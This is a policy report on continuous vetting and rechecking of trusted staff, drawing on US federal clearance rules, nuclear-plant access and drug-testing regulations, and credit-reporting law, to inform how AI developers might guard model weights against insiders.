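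The government can suspend a clearance holder's access while it investigates. Afterwards, the adjudicator may take no further action, revoke the clearance or let the holder keep it with conditions. Possible conditions mentioned in SEAD 4 are extra monitoring, limits on access, regular financial statements and counselling. If an engineer is repaying her debts, financial statements every few months would show the government whether she had fallen behind again.

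If the government intends to revoke someone's clearance, it sends them a written statement of reasons. They can answer in writing or ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. They can then appeal to a board. They can bring a lawyer at their own expense. Courts can examine whether the government followed its procedures, but since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, they have generally refused to review the security judgement itself.

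### The 2026 rule on dismissing federal employees

Losing a clearance ends a person's access to secrets, but a separate system determines whether they can remain a federal employee. It assesses what OPM calls suitability, meaning whether a person's character and conduct fit them for government service. Until recently, an alert about a long-serving employee rarely led to a suitability case, because OPM could remove such a person on suitability grounds only for lying or fraud in getting the job. Government Executive (2026) reported that agencies handled other misconduct through ordinary dismissal procedures, and that employees could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a body outside OPM.

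In June 2026, OPM revised the suitability regulation, 5 CFR part 731. OPM's *Implementation Guide* (2026) explains that since 30 July, OPM can act on an employee's conduct after hiring and can bar the person from jobs across the government. OPM can act only after the agency refers the case, and the agency may still use its ordinary procedures instead or at the same time. In one of OPM's examples, a continuous vetting alert shows that an employee has been arrested for felony fraud committed off duty. The agency should gather evidence and then refer the case to OPM. Repeated lateness and a heated argument with a colleague would remain an ordinary disciplinary matter.

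OPM's *Suitability and Fitness Processing Manual* (2026) states that "A CV alert alone is not evidence", where CV means continuous vetting. After an alert about an arrest or other conduct, agencies must confirm what happened through sources such as court files, employment records or badge logs. They cannot base a referral on classified information. If the first hint came from a classified source, the agency must establish the facts in a form that the employee can see and answer.

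During the inquiry, the agency can place the employee on leave, move him to lower-risk work or restrict his access. It also flags the case in a government-wide database, so he cannot escape the inquiry by resigning and joining another agency.

Scott Kupor, OPM's director, argued in OPM's announcement that the government had long had stronger tools for rejecting an applicant than for dealing with the same misconduct by an employee. Continuous vetting makes that mismatch more visible because it turns up more conduct after hiring. Since 2 September, OPM's *Suitability Action Appeals* (2026) has required employees to appeal suitability decisions to OPM instead of the Merit Systems Protection Board, and OPM's manual excludes judicial review. This concentrates power in OPM, which both orders removals and hears the appeals against them. Unions sued in August, and Wagner (2026) reported in *Unions*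 that they argue OPM's recent changes circumvent the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978.

Clearance decisions remain on their own track, although a single arrest can start both processes.

### Enrolment by mid-2026

The latest quarterly report, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), covers April to June 2026, the third quarter of the US government's fiscal year. Enrolment grew faster in that quarter than in the two before it, and agencies had almost stopped ordering reinvestigations:

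| Quarter | Share of whole workforce enrolled | Share of non-sensitive public trust staff enrolled | Reinvestigations scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 72% | 27% | 1,364 |
| October–December 2025 | 74% | 34% | 337 |
| January–March 2026 | 74% | 35% | 100 |
| April–June 2026 | 78% | 54% | 73 |

DCSA retired periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. It is still finishing those that agencies had already ordered.

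Enrolment of public trust staff is well behind schedule. In January 2025, the council said it would finish by that October, according to *Federal Workforce* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The council now expects to be mostly done by the end of 2026. The Department of Homeland Security has agreed to enrol more of its people, which should help. Agencies are recounting their public trust staff after job cuts, so part of any further rise in the share enrolled may come from a smaller total. Low-risk staff are due to start enrolling in the summer of 2027, and the whole workforce should be enrolled by September 2028.

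The checks on enrolled people vary with their stage of continuous vetting. The council numbers these stages 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0, with fuller coverage at the higher stages. National security staff have reached 1.5. They are expected to move to 2.0 in fiscal 2028, but this depends on new features in National Background Investigation Services, the delayed computer system behind the reform.

The council rated its work on managing risk "Poor" because of these delays, meaning the goal falls significantly short of its targets or deadlines. It had rated the same goal "Fair" in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for late 2025, when fewer people were enrolled. Enrolment numbers also reveal little about what happens after an alert, and contractors were pressing DCSA for figures on that in September 2026, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026).

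## How well continuous vetting finds real risks

Past espionage cases suggest that people often become a risk after hiring and that many of them show signs of trouble first. But rechecking staff is only worthwhile if the employer sees those signs in time and acts on them. The US government has tried continuous vetting on several million people. Its published figures provide a fair amount of information about how many alerts the checks produce, but very little about what the alerts prevent.

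### How many alerts, and how many matter

Continuous vetting produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred enrolled people each quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's figures for late 2025. An alert is actionable if it contains something the government did not already know. That is four or five alerts a year per hundred people, but the rate may not be stable. The job-site article *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* estimates, from measuring the bars on an official chart, that actionable alerts fell from about 125,000 in one quarter of 2025 to about 50,000 in the next. The council did not explain the drop.

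The most detailed breakdown is older and covers only contractors. DCSA (2021), the agency that runs the checks, gave these figures to an industry committee in October 2021, when it had enrolled about 975,000 contractor staff:

| Stage | Number | Per 100 enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Valid alerts | 44,000 | 4.5 |
| Valid alerts with information new to the government | 19,000 | 1.9 |
| People concerned | 16,000 | 1.6 |
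| Clearances refused or revoked as a result | at most 1,153 | at most 0.12 |

DCSA also gave an alert rate of 6%. If that means six alerts per hundred people over the same period, about three quarters of all alerts were valid. Most were about crime or money. The government already knew about the problem in 57% of the valid alerts, usually because the person or somebody else had reported it.

The last row is an upper limit. DCSA divided contractor refusals and revocations among five sources, none of which accounted for more than 1,153. One of those sources combined alerts with incident reports and other requests. So if the figures cover the same year, at most about 7% of the people with alerts lost their clearance, and the true share is probably lower. This could mean that most alerts are minor, that adjudicators accept most explanations, or both.

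Other counts are hard to compare with these. Rap Back, the FBI's fingerprint service, produced 2,232 alerts from more than 602,000 enrolled people during part of 2024, according to ClearanceJobs Blog's *Security Clearance Process* (2024). Some of those alerts were only court updates on criminal charges. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter of 2026, Jamison reported, and rated 92% of them low risk, 6% medium and 2% high. The department evidently counts many things as alerts that DCSA does not.

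None of these figures measures prevented thefts. If the government takes away a debtor's access after an alert, nobody will find out whether he would have misused it.

### How much earlier the government learns of a problem

DCSA estimates that continuous vetting reveals problem behaviour three years earlier than reinvestigation did for high-risk positions, and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. Its 2021 figures for contractors were similar, at two years and seven months for Top Secret clearances and seven years and one month for Secret clearances.

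The 2021 figures measure the time from an alert to the date when the next reinvestigation was due, so they depend mostly on the reinvestigation schedule. On the five-year schedule for Top Secret, the average wait between an event and the next check is 2.5 years, so almost any system that searches records daily would produce about the same figure. The ten-year schedule for Secret gives an average of five years. The reported figure is higher, which may mean that many alerts concerned people whose last investigation was recent. The comparison also assumes that nobody would have reported the problem before the next reinvestigation.

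In Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021), William Lietzau, then DCSA's director, described two risks that continuous vetting caught early. One employee was wanted for attempted murder and assault, and the next reinvestigation was five and a half years away. Another was under investigation for ties to a terrorist organisation. DCSA learned of this three days after enrolling him and might otherwise not have known for eight years. An agency promoting its own system will naturally pick its best examples, but it is hard to argue that the government should have waited for the next scheduled check in either case.

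Finding a risk several years sooner matters less to an AI developer, which could lose its model weights in an afternoon. Even a prompt alert has to be reviewed, which took the Department of Homeland Security 13 days on average.

### The growing queue behind the alerts

DCSA has not published a comparable figure for how long its alerts take to resolve. ClearanceJobs reported that contractors asked for one in September 2026, along with information about what kinds of alerts arise. LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, said that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs or programmes. DCSA said it was collecting more data and had trouble reaching some of the people its alerts were about.

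Open follow-up cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in April to June 2026, which suggests that the delays could get worse. The Performance Accountability Council attributed a rise in DCSA's total pending investigations to these cases and to a surge of requests from the military and other agencies. The new total is unclear because the council's main report for the quarter gives about 121,000 cases, its supplement gives over 152,000, and neither explains the difference.

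The two series had agreed a quarter earlier, at roughly 101,000. The gap of about 31,000 is close to the number of follow-up cases, so the supplement may include them while the main report does not. But a footnote in the supplement limits its total to initial investigations, which should exclude follow-ups, and the Performance Accountability Council lists follow-up work among the causes of the rise in the smaller total. The council also revises its past figures, and later changed its late-2025 figure from 117,000 to 109,000. The figures support only the broad conclusion that the backlog grew by between 20% and 50% in three months.

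An employer that copies this system can cheaply extend automated searches to more people and databases, but adding investigators is expensive. Each new source of alerts adds to the investigators' queue, and a serious case may wait behind minor ones unless someone sorts them well.

### What the auditors found

*Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee from Congress's audit office, GAO, reports long delays to National Background Investigation Services, the computer system meant to run the new vetting. The Pentagon began developing it in 2016 and planned to finish in 2019, but now aims for fiscal year 2027. The government had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones by 2024, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Continuous vetting still runs on the old systems, and a third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted it.

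Agencies still mostly like continuous vetting. In GAO's 2024 survey of 45 agencies, at least 31 volunteered that continuous vetting or related record checks had reduced risk, saved money or helped in some other way. About 51% of agencies said the wider reform had improved their ability to manage risk, compared with 22% of contractors. But that question was about taking on new people, so the answers are little evidence of how well vetting catches an existing employee who has become a threat. An estimated 35% of contractors had trouble getting information about investigations that followed an alert. DCSA's director told GAO that the government was not yet continuously vetting everyone it had enrolled, so enrolment figures overstate coverage.

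Outsiders cannot easily check whether continuous vetting works. GAO asked Congress to require measures of how well continuous evaluation performs, including its quality, and Congress did so in December 2022. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 statistics that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had collected from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024. It found that 63% of them, and 86% of those on continuous vetting, were inaccurate or incomplete. Officials said they used only the data on speed to judge progress towards their goals.

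### When a warning exists and nobody acts

Two audits from late 2026 found that workers had kept their badges or sensitive positions despite existing warnings. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that some workers at about 20 airports kept active badges for months after the government had issued notices that should have disqualified them. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a similar finding about US Citizenship and Immigration Services. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the suggestion that these immigration employees had spent years in national security posts without proper vetting.

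Information can also be lost before it reaches anyone who could withdraw access. On 16 September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a contractor with a Secret clearance and a valid pass, shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. He had received the clearance in 2008 as a new sailor, after leaving a 2004 arrest in Seattle off his form. Investigators found the arrest, but their summary described him as deflating a car's tyres and omitted that he had shot them.

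Police arrested Alexis twice more while he was in the Navy, in Georgia in 2008 for disorderly conduct and in Texas in 2010 after he fired a gun through the ceiling of his flat. The Navy's later investigation found that his superiors had not reported such incidents to the office that decided on clearances. He left the Navy in 2011 with his clearance intact, which helped him get contract work. In August 2013, on a job in Rhode Island, he told police that people were following him and sending vibrations into his body. The police reported this to the local naval base. His employer withdrew his access for about two days, then restored it without telling the government.

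Automated record checks might have helped here by showing the government both later arrests, the second three years before the shooting. But prosecutors did not charge him over the gun, and an adjudicator might have accepted his explanation that it went off by accident. The clearest warning was the conversation with police in Rhode Island. It did not lead to an arrest, so it would probably not have appeared in any database that continuous vetting searches. Someone at the base or the company would have had to pass it on.

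Record checks had even less to find in Jack Teixeira's case. Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, posted secrets to an online chat group for about a year before the FBI arrested him in April 2023. He later received a 15-year prison sentence. Colleagues had seen him taking notes from classified material in September 2022. The next month, supervisors told him to stop exploring intelligence unrelated to his job, but in January 2023 somebody saw him looking at such intelligence again.

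The Air Force's inspector general found that several people in the unit knew about some of this, and that a few who knew most of it deliberately did not report the full details. Some feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that the leaks would probably have ended months sooner if any of them had spoken up.

No publicly known arrest or unpaid debt from those months could have set off an alert. His school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons, but that was before he enlisted, so it was for the first investigation to consider. The useful evidence was what his colleagues saw, which the unit already knew, and the logs of his searches on classified systems.

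### Why most alerts concern people who are no threat

Even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, two of whom are real threats, and its checks flag 80% of real threats and 5% of everyone else. On average, the checks would flag about 50 harmless people and fewer than two real threats. These numbers are invented, although 5% a year is close to the government's rate of new alerts.

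The checks will flag 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 real threats on average, and 998 × 0.05 = 49.9 other people. The share of flagged people who are real threats is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 1.6 / (1.6 + 49.9) ≈ 3%

where *p* is the proportion of staff who are threats, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The other 97% may well have real debts or real arrests. The alerts about them are false only as signs of a threat to the company.

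A second stage of review can improve these odds a great deal. Its effect depends on how many real threats it keeps and how many other people it clears:

| Process | Real threats still flagged | Others still flagged | Share who are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 1.6 | 49.9 | 3% |
| Review keeps 90% of threats, clears 90% of others | 1.44 | 5.0 | 22% |
| Review keeps 90% of threats, clears 98% of others | 1.44 | 1.0 | 59% |
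| Review keeps 50% of threats, clears 98% of others | 0.8 | 1.0 | 44% |

The review only achieves this if it brings in new information. An analyst who rereads the same credit report will tend to repeat the first mistake, whereas one who asks the employee for an explanation may be shown a hospital bill. Review also misses some real threats. Of the two threats in the second row, the first check misses 0.4 on average and the reviewer wrongly clears another 0.16, so more than a quarter go undetected. A second look can clear the wrong person, as it did when Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

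The company's response should also depend on the odds. A 3% chance may justify a phone call or a short pause in access to the most sensitive files. Neither 3% nor 22% can justify dismissal, since even at 22%, nearly four in five of the people still under suspicion would be innocent. Mistaken suspicion also damages trust, a harm the table does not include.

A small AI company cannot measure its own error rates. To measure its detection rate to within about ten percentage points, it would need roughly 60 confirmed threats, and it may never have one. Even if it had two and caught both, the company could not conclude that its method is reliable, because a method that catches only half of all threats would catch both a quarter of the time. It also would not know about a third person who escaped notice.

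False alarms are easier to count, but a group of 30 people with access to weights is too small to estimate even the false-alarm rate reliably. If the true rate is 5%, a round of checks has about a one-in-five chance of flagging nobody, and the company might wrongly conclude that its method produces no false alarms. It could use the government's figures instead, but those come from a different workforce and from databases that private employers cannot search. A vendor that advertises a detection rate for insider threats should have to explain where it found enough cases to measure that rate.

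### Risks that leave no record

Record checks can detect only events that someone has recorded, and several common reasons for betraying an employer may never appear in any database.

Continuous vetting can miss people motivated by ideology. A researcher who decides that her company should not control a powerful model, or that her home country deserves a copy, may have no new debt and have broken no law. This is a large gap, because among Americans who began spying after 1989, loyalty to another country or cause was the main motive almost as often as money. Monitoring employees' opinions as well would flag many who hold strong views but would never steal anything.

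A private grievance may be just as hard to find. If a manager takes credit for an engineer's work, the only traces may be a curt email and a poor performance review. The employer already holds both, but security staff are unlikely to read them. The engineer's colleagues may know how angry he is.

A foreign recruitment attempt can be even harder to detect. It might begin with a message on a networking site, followed by an offer to pay the employee for an opinion on a technical question, and then dinner with a friendly investor. If the recruiter threatens a relative abroad, the employee may not tell anyone.

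Payment for a theft can make an employee's financial records look better. If the engineer with gambling debts sells a copy of the weights and uses the money to pay her lenders, the overdue balances disappear and her credit file suggests that her finances have recovered. Searching the file further would not reveal the sale, so an analyst would have to ask her where the money came from before closing the alert.

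## How nuclear operators reassess staff after hiring

Private employers cannot search most of the databases used for continuous vetting, but nuclear operators must still reassess their trusted staff. Private companies own most US nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires each operator to decide who may enter sensitive areas without an escort, and to keep reviewing that decision for as long as the person has access. The NRC sets the minimum checks, and the operator carries them out.

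### The initial check

The main requirements are in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 73.56). They apply to anyone who enters a plant's protected areas without an escort, and to anyone who could harm its safety or security electronically, even remotely. A remote network administrator may therefore need the same approval as an on-site guard.

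Before granting access, the operator verifies the applicant's identity, questions past employers, reads a full credit report, speaks to referees outside the family and obtains the applicant's criminal record from the FBI. If an applicant has lived abroad and has less than seven years of US credit history, the operator has to seek financial information from the other country and document the attempt. AI developers, which recruit worldwide, would often face the same problem.

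A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist also assesses every applicant, using a standard psychological test. Applicants whose scores suggest a problem go on to an interview, as does everyone applying for a critical job. Critical jobs include reactor operators, armed guards, the managers who grant access and the administrators of plant networks. One manager, the reviewing official, then weighs all the results and decides whether to grant access.

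### Watching, reporting and rechecking

Everyone with access must watch for worrying behaviour in everyone else, which the rule calls behavioural observation. New staff learn how to do this and pass an exam before they get access, then take a refresher about once a year. Anyone who notices such behaviour must tell a manager or the reviewing official, who must then reassess the person.

Staff must also report their own arrests, criminal charges and most other court matters, but not minor ones such as speeding tickets. The reviewing official has to reconsider the person's access on the day the report arrives. This deadline is demanding, given that the Department of Homeland Security takes 13 days on average to review an alert.

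Other reviews run on a schedule:

- A supervisor reviews each person every year, and interviews anyone he sees too rarely to judge.
- The operator rechecks criminal and credit records at least every five years, or every three for critical jobs.
- People in critical jobs also have a psychological reassessment at least every five years.
- For each vital area of the plant, a manager re-approves the list of people allowed in at least every 31 days. Only those who still need access may stay on it.

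If an operator misses the deadline for rechecking someone, it must withdraw that person's access until the recheck is finished. By contrast, federal agencies with a backlog of reinvestigations let people keep their access while they waited.

If the engineer with gambling debts administered a plant's network, her job would count as critical, so her three-year recheck would fall about six months after her first missed card payment. In a job on the five-year schedule, the recheck would come two and a half years after the missed payment. A colleague might notice a change in her sooner, but 73.56 does not require the engineer to report the debt itself.

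### Temporary removal, return and appeal

If the reviewing official has reason to doubt someone's trustworthiness, the official must at least suspend the person's access while investigating. Under the rule, this suspension is an "administrative withdrawal", which is distinct from a finding against the person. If the operator started the review itself and the person passes, the operator must immediately remove from the person's record anything that links them to the suspension. The operator also may not describe the suspension to other plants as a denial of access.

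Operators share unfavourable decisions, and no other plant may let the person into its protected areas, even under escort, until they have gone through the whole initial process again. The person can learn the reasons, submit further information and ask for an impartial review by managers who were not involved, but they remain barred in the meantime. A defence contractor's employee whose clearance is revoked by the government has stronger protection, because they can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.

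The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories and factories that make US nuclear weapons, has a stricter scheme called the Human Reliability Program. It covers people who work with nuclear weapons or large amounts of weapons-usable material. Many of them work for private contractors. Chirayath (2024) writes in *Analysis of Human Reliability Program Data* that such schemes aim to prevent insider threats and to ensure that people with critical access are reliable and physically and mentally suitable.

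The programme's rules, 10 CFR Part 712, require recertification every year. A supervisor, a doctor, a psychologist and government security staff review the person, and an official then decides based on the combined results. Participants also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. A yearly cycle costs more than the NRC's schedule, but it lets a psychologist see everyone each year and notice changes since the last review.

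Under Part 712, a supervisor who reasonably believes that someone has become unreliable must take them off sensitive duties at once and give written reasons within 24 hours. The removal is a precaution and is not in itself grounds for cutting the person's pay. Afterwards, the department can reinstate them, revoke their certification or keep them off those duties until they complete a step such as medical treatment. This shows that an employer can withdraw someone's access without ending their employment, as the company in the gambling example would need to do.

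### Drug tests and working hours

A separate set of NRC rules on fitness for duty, 10 CFR Part 26, requires operators to test people for drugs and alcohol before granting access, at random afterwards, and whenever someone's behaviour gives cause. Part 26 also limits the hours of staff such as reactor operators, maintenance workers and guards, who may generally work no more than 16 hours in any 24 and 72 hours in any seven days. Insider risk includes carelessness as well as theft, and an exhausted administrator can leave a system open by mistake.

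In 2025, 1,174 nuclear workers failed drug or alcohol tests, the highest total in five years, and operators caught a record 293 trying to cheat, according to Moltzen's *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (2026). The latest official rates are draft results for 2021 in the NRC's *Fitness for Duty Program Performance and Trends and Regulatory Updates* (2022), which show that 1.16% of tests before access and 0.60% of random tests were positive. The positive rate for random tests was 0.29% in 2005, but the NRC overhauled its testing rules in 2008, so the two years are not strictly comparable.

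In draft 2018 figures from the US health agency SAMHSA (2019), tests before access produced about 75% of the positive results among contractors, but only 28% among the operators' own employees. The other 72% of employees' positive results came from people who already had access or were returning under follow-up testing. Part of the difference arises because contractors move between plants and take an entry test each time. For employees, a single test at the start would have missed most of the violations that the programme found.

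A worker who fails a drug test loses access for at least 14 days the first time and at least five years the second. Anyone caught cheating loses access permanently. To return after a failed test, a worker needs an expert's assessment and must then take follow-up tests.

Moltzen describes a reactor operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee who took a random drug test on 17 July 2025. He worked a shift at the reactor two days later, and on 28 July the laboratory reported cocaine in his sample. When he tried to regain access two months later, he tested positive again. No supervisor had identified a reason to test him in July, so without the random test he might have kept working.

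### What the NRC wants to relax

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would relax several of the checks on existing staff:

| Check | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | At hiring, then every three or five years | At hiring only |
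| Criminal record | Every three or five years | Less often for operators that join Rap Back or a similar alert service |
| Supervisor's review | Every year for everyone | Every year only for people whose supervisor sees them too rarely to judge |
| Random drug and alcohol tests per year | 50% of the workforce | 25% for most of the operator's own employees, 50% for contractors and critical staff |
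| Audit of the operator's access programme | Every two years | Every three years |

The NRC extended the comment period in July. The proposal was apparently still pending at the end of October, because *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the president's order.

The NRC is also retiring its separate inspection procedures for access authorisation and fitness for duty and moving their most important parts into broader procedures, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Inspectors will still examine a sample of each plant's fitness-for-duty work.

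The proposal to stop rechecking credit matters most for AI companies. The NRC argues that repeated credit checks have added little value and that criminal records and behavioural observation reveal problems better, but it gives no figures. Its conclusion may also depend on the threat. Nuclear plant operators mainly worry about sabotage and impaired staff, whereas an AI developer has files that a foreign government would pay for, and a third of the American spies in Herbig's study had trouble with debt.

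The changes to random testing have drawn more opposition. New York State objected that the NRC had not properly analysed the effects of halving the rate, and an electrical workers' union also criticised the changes. The NRC points to 35 years of data in which operators' own employees have tested positive much less often than contractors. But if testing deters drug use, employees' low rate of positive tests is partly a result of the testing and may rise once there is less of it.

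If an operator tests people at random at a rate of *r* tests per person per year, someone who starts using drugs will wait an average of 1/*r* years for the next test. That is two years at the 50% rate and four years at 25%. A fixed test every two years would cut the average wait to one year, but people could plan their drug use around it.

Random checks also work poorly in small groups, where staff can start to see a pattern in who is picked and when. The NRC's proposal would require plants with few workers to join a pool shared by several operators, with an outside administrator picking the names. A company with 30 people who can access its model weights would have the same problem with any random check.

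### How well colleagues notice trouble

The NRC's argument for dropping credit rechecks depends on behavioural observation being effective. The evidence for that is thin and mostly indirect. Some of it comes from drug tests for cause, which usually follow something that a colleague or supervisor has noticed. The NRC's *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 2005* reports that 9.13% of these tests were positive, about 31 times the rate for random tests. The for-cause category also included tests after accidents, so the rate doesn't reflect observation alone, but people's suspicions still seem to have been far better than chance.

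Trained observers also missed many cases. In SAMHSA's 2018 figures for operators' own employees, random tests produced 46.5% of the positive results and tests for cause only 8.7%. Most of the people caught at random had presumably been working among trained observers who had not reported them. Some will have used drugs only at home and shown no signs at work, so training could not have helped observers detect them.

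A common criticism of behavioural observation is that colleagues see more than they report. The test results do not show whether this is true, because they do not distinguish signs that nobody noticed from signs that someone noticed but did not report. People have a reason to hesitate under the nuclear rule, since any report obliges the reviewing official to reassess the person's access, and a friend may lose their job as a result. Some of Jack Teixeira's colleagues kept quiet for a similar reason.

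Disloyalty is probably harder to spot than drinking. A colleague can smell alcohol or see someone stumble, but an engineer preparing to copy files may behave normally. The 9.13% figure therefore likely overstates what observation could do for an AI company.

### What an AI company could do without a similar law

An AI developer could adopt much of this system through ordinary management, without a regulator, though employment law limits how far it can go. It could train colleagues to notice changes, require staff to report arrests, have managers re-approve access every month and offer an internal appeal. It could also promise to restore access and clear the person's record if a concern proves unfounded.

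Other parts depend on government power. The Atomic Energy Act requires nuclear operators to fingerprint staff for FBI record checks, and an AI company has no equivalent right to those records. Part 26 requires random drug testing, but many ordinary employers face state limits on it. Psychological assessments and other health questions raise problems under disability law for employers that aren't specifically required by law to use them.

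Nuclear plants share records, so a worker who refuses a check at one plant cannot move to another without the new plant finding out. An AI researcher who dislikes a company's checks can join a competitor that has none, so a company that adopts checks on its own has to keep them tolerable to people with other offers.

Sensitive jobs are also easier to separate from ordinary ones at a nuclear plant than at an AI company. A plant has fences and fixed posts, and the NRC can list most of the critical jobs by title. At an AI company, permissions change with projects, and a researcher may need the model weights for a month and not again for a year. A list of critical job titles would soon be out of date, so the company would have to use current permissions to decide whom to recheck.

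Reactor operators work in shifts with a regular crew and follow written procedures, so colleagues can easily notice a change in someone's behaviour. Such changes are harder to notice among AI researchers, who often choose their own hours and methods, and some of whom work from home. For example, a plant supervisor might worry about someone working alone at two in the morning, but an AI researcher doing the same may only be dealing with a failed training run.

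## Rechecking current employees with purchased background reports in the United States

AI developers lack the legal powers behind the checks at nuclear plants, but they can buy background reports on existing staff, just as they do on applicants. The main federal law on these reports, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, allows rechecks if the employer follows certain steps. Some states, including California, are stricter. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026).

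### When the federal act applies

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers consumer reports, which contain information about a person's credit, character, reputation or way of life that a consumer reporting agency supplies for purposes such as employment. These agencies include credit bureaus and firms that sell criminal-record searches. Employment purposes include deciding whether to keep, promote or reassign a current employee. If a vendor continuously monitors court records and alerts the employer when an employee's name appears, the alert is very likely a consumer report too.

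An employer whose own staff look up court records, without using an agency, falls outside the federal act.

In a 2011 report compiling the agency's guidance on the act, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff thought it could protect contractors as well as employees. Some trial courts have since disagreed, but an AI developer whose contractors can access model weights would be safest treating both groups alike.

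### The steps for a current employee

Most of the steps are in the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*:

1. The employer tells the employee in writing that it may obtain a consumer report for employment purposes. This disclosure must be in a document of its own.
2. The employee authorises the report in writing. Her authorisation can go on the same document as the disclosure.
3. The employer certifies to the agency that it has done both, that it will follow the steps below, and that it won't use the report to break equal-opportunity laws.
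4. Before taking any adverse action based even partly on the report, the employer gives her a copy of it and a written summary of her rights.
5. The employer waits long enough for her to point out mistakes. The act sets no minimum, and many employers allow five business days. If she disputes an entry with the agency, the agency generally has 30 days to reinvestigate.
6. If the employer goes ahead, it sends a final notice. This names the agency, explains that the agency did not make the decision, and tells her how to get a free copy and dispute the report.

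Employers often get the first step wrong by adding other material to the disclosure. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled in 2017 that an employer broke the act by including in the disclosure a clause that released the employer from liability. In 2019 it ruled against an employer that had put disclosures required by state law in the same document. CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports* explains that an employer can hand over the disclosure with other papers, provided the disclosure is a separate document.

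"Adverse action" covers any employment decision that harms a current employee. The FTC's staff gave the example of someone who loses an assignment because it requires a security clearance, even though her pay stays the same. Taking away a person's access to model weights could therefore count, which complicates the advice to suspend access on the afternoon an alert arrives. If the alert came from a purchased report, the employer should at least send the employee the report before suspending access. It is unclear whether the employer must also wait after sending it if the suspension is short and paid.

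The head of a government agency can delay the notice by finding in writing that it would, for example, endanger a national security investigation. Private companies have no such exception, even when they hold valuable secrets.

An employer that carelessly breaks the act owes the employee her actual losses and legal fees. If the violation is wilful, which the Supreme Court has ruled includes reckless violations, she can instead claim $100 to $1,000 without proving any loss, and a court can add punitive damages. For 40 employees, those claims would total $4,000 to $40,000 before any punitive damages. That is very little for an AI developer, though class actions can make the same mistake expensive for an employer with thousands of staff.

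### One signature for a whole career

An employer that rechecks people every year can ask once for standing consent, often called evergreen consent, which authorises every report during a person's employment.

The federal act seems to allow standing consent. It requires the disclosure "at any time before the report is procured" and sets no expiry date. The FTC's staff read it the same way in 2011, provided the disclosure clearly tells the employee that it covers reports obtained after hiring as well as the first one. Their view does not bind courts, but it is the most direct official support for standing consent.

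The best-known court case concerns Lisa Kelchner, who had worked at a Pennsylvania nursing home for about 19 years. In 2001, her employer asked staff to sign a form authorising future reports. When she refused, it cut her hours to zero. It then offered her a form limited to investigating theft, fraud and other dishonesty, and warned that it would consider her to have abandoned her job unless she signed. She refused again and lost the job.

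Kelchner argued that an employer could not use a blanket consent form, and that consent given under threat of dismissal was not real consent. A federal appeals court rejected both arguments. In *Kelchner v. Sycamore Manor Health Center*, Judge Fuentes (2005) found the words "at any time" unambiguous and saw nothing in the act that stops an employer from dismissing someone who refuses to sign, at least where either side can end the job at will.

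The decision supports yearly rechecks less than it appears to. The court marked it as not precedential, and it would not bind courts in California anyway. The nursing home never obtained a report on Kelchner and wanted one only if it had something to investigate. The court left open the possibility that an employer may run routine reports on people it does not suspect, but did not decide the question. The act's definition helps employers more, because it lists retention among the permitted purposes and does not mention suspicion.

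### Investigations of suspected misconduct

Employers do not always have to warn an employee before investigating her. Section 603(y) of the act excludes some reports that an outside investigator makes to an employer about suspected misconduct at work, or about compliance with the law or the employer's existing written policies. If activity monitoring showed the engineer with gambling debts sending weight files to an unfamiliar destination, her company could hire an investigator without asking her permission. If it then dismissed her because of the findings, it would have to give her a summary of them but could withhold the investigator's sources.

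A company might try to fit yearly rechecks into this exclusion by writing a policy that requires them, then calling each one an investigation of compliance. This fails for credit checks, because the exclusion does not cover inquiries into a person's creditworthiness. The argument is possible for criminal records, but a court would probably be reluctant to accept it, because any employer could then escape the act's main protections by adopting a policy. Routine rescreening also starts with no suspicion of anyone, so the employer has no misconduct to investigate.

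### California's law on investigative reports

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies to reports about a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. Federal law treats a report as "investigative" only if it draws on interviews. California dropped that condition, so an ordinary criminal records search falls under ICRAA.

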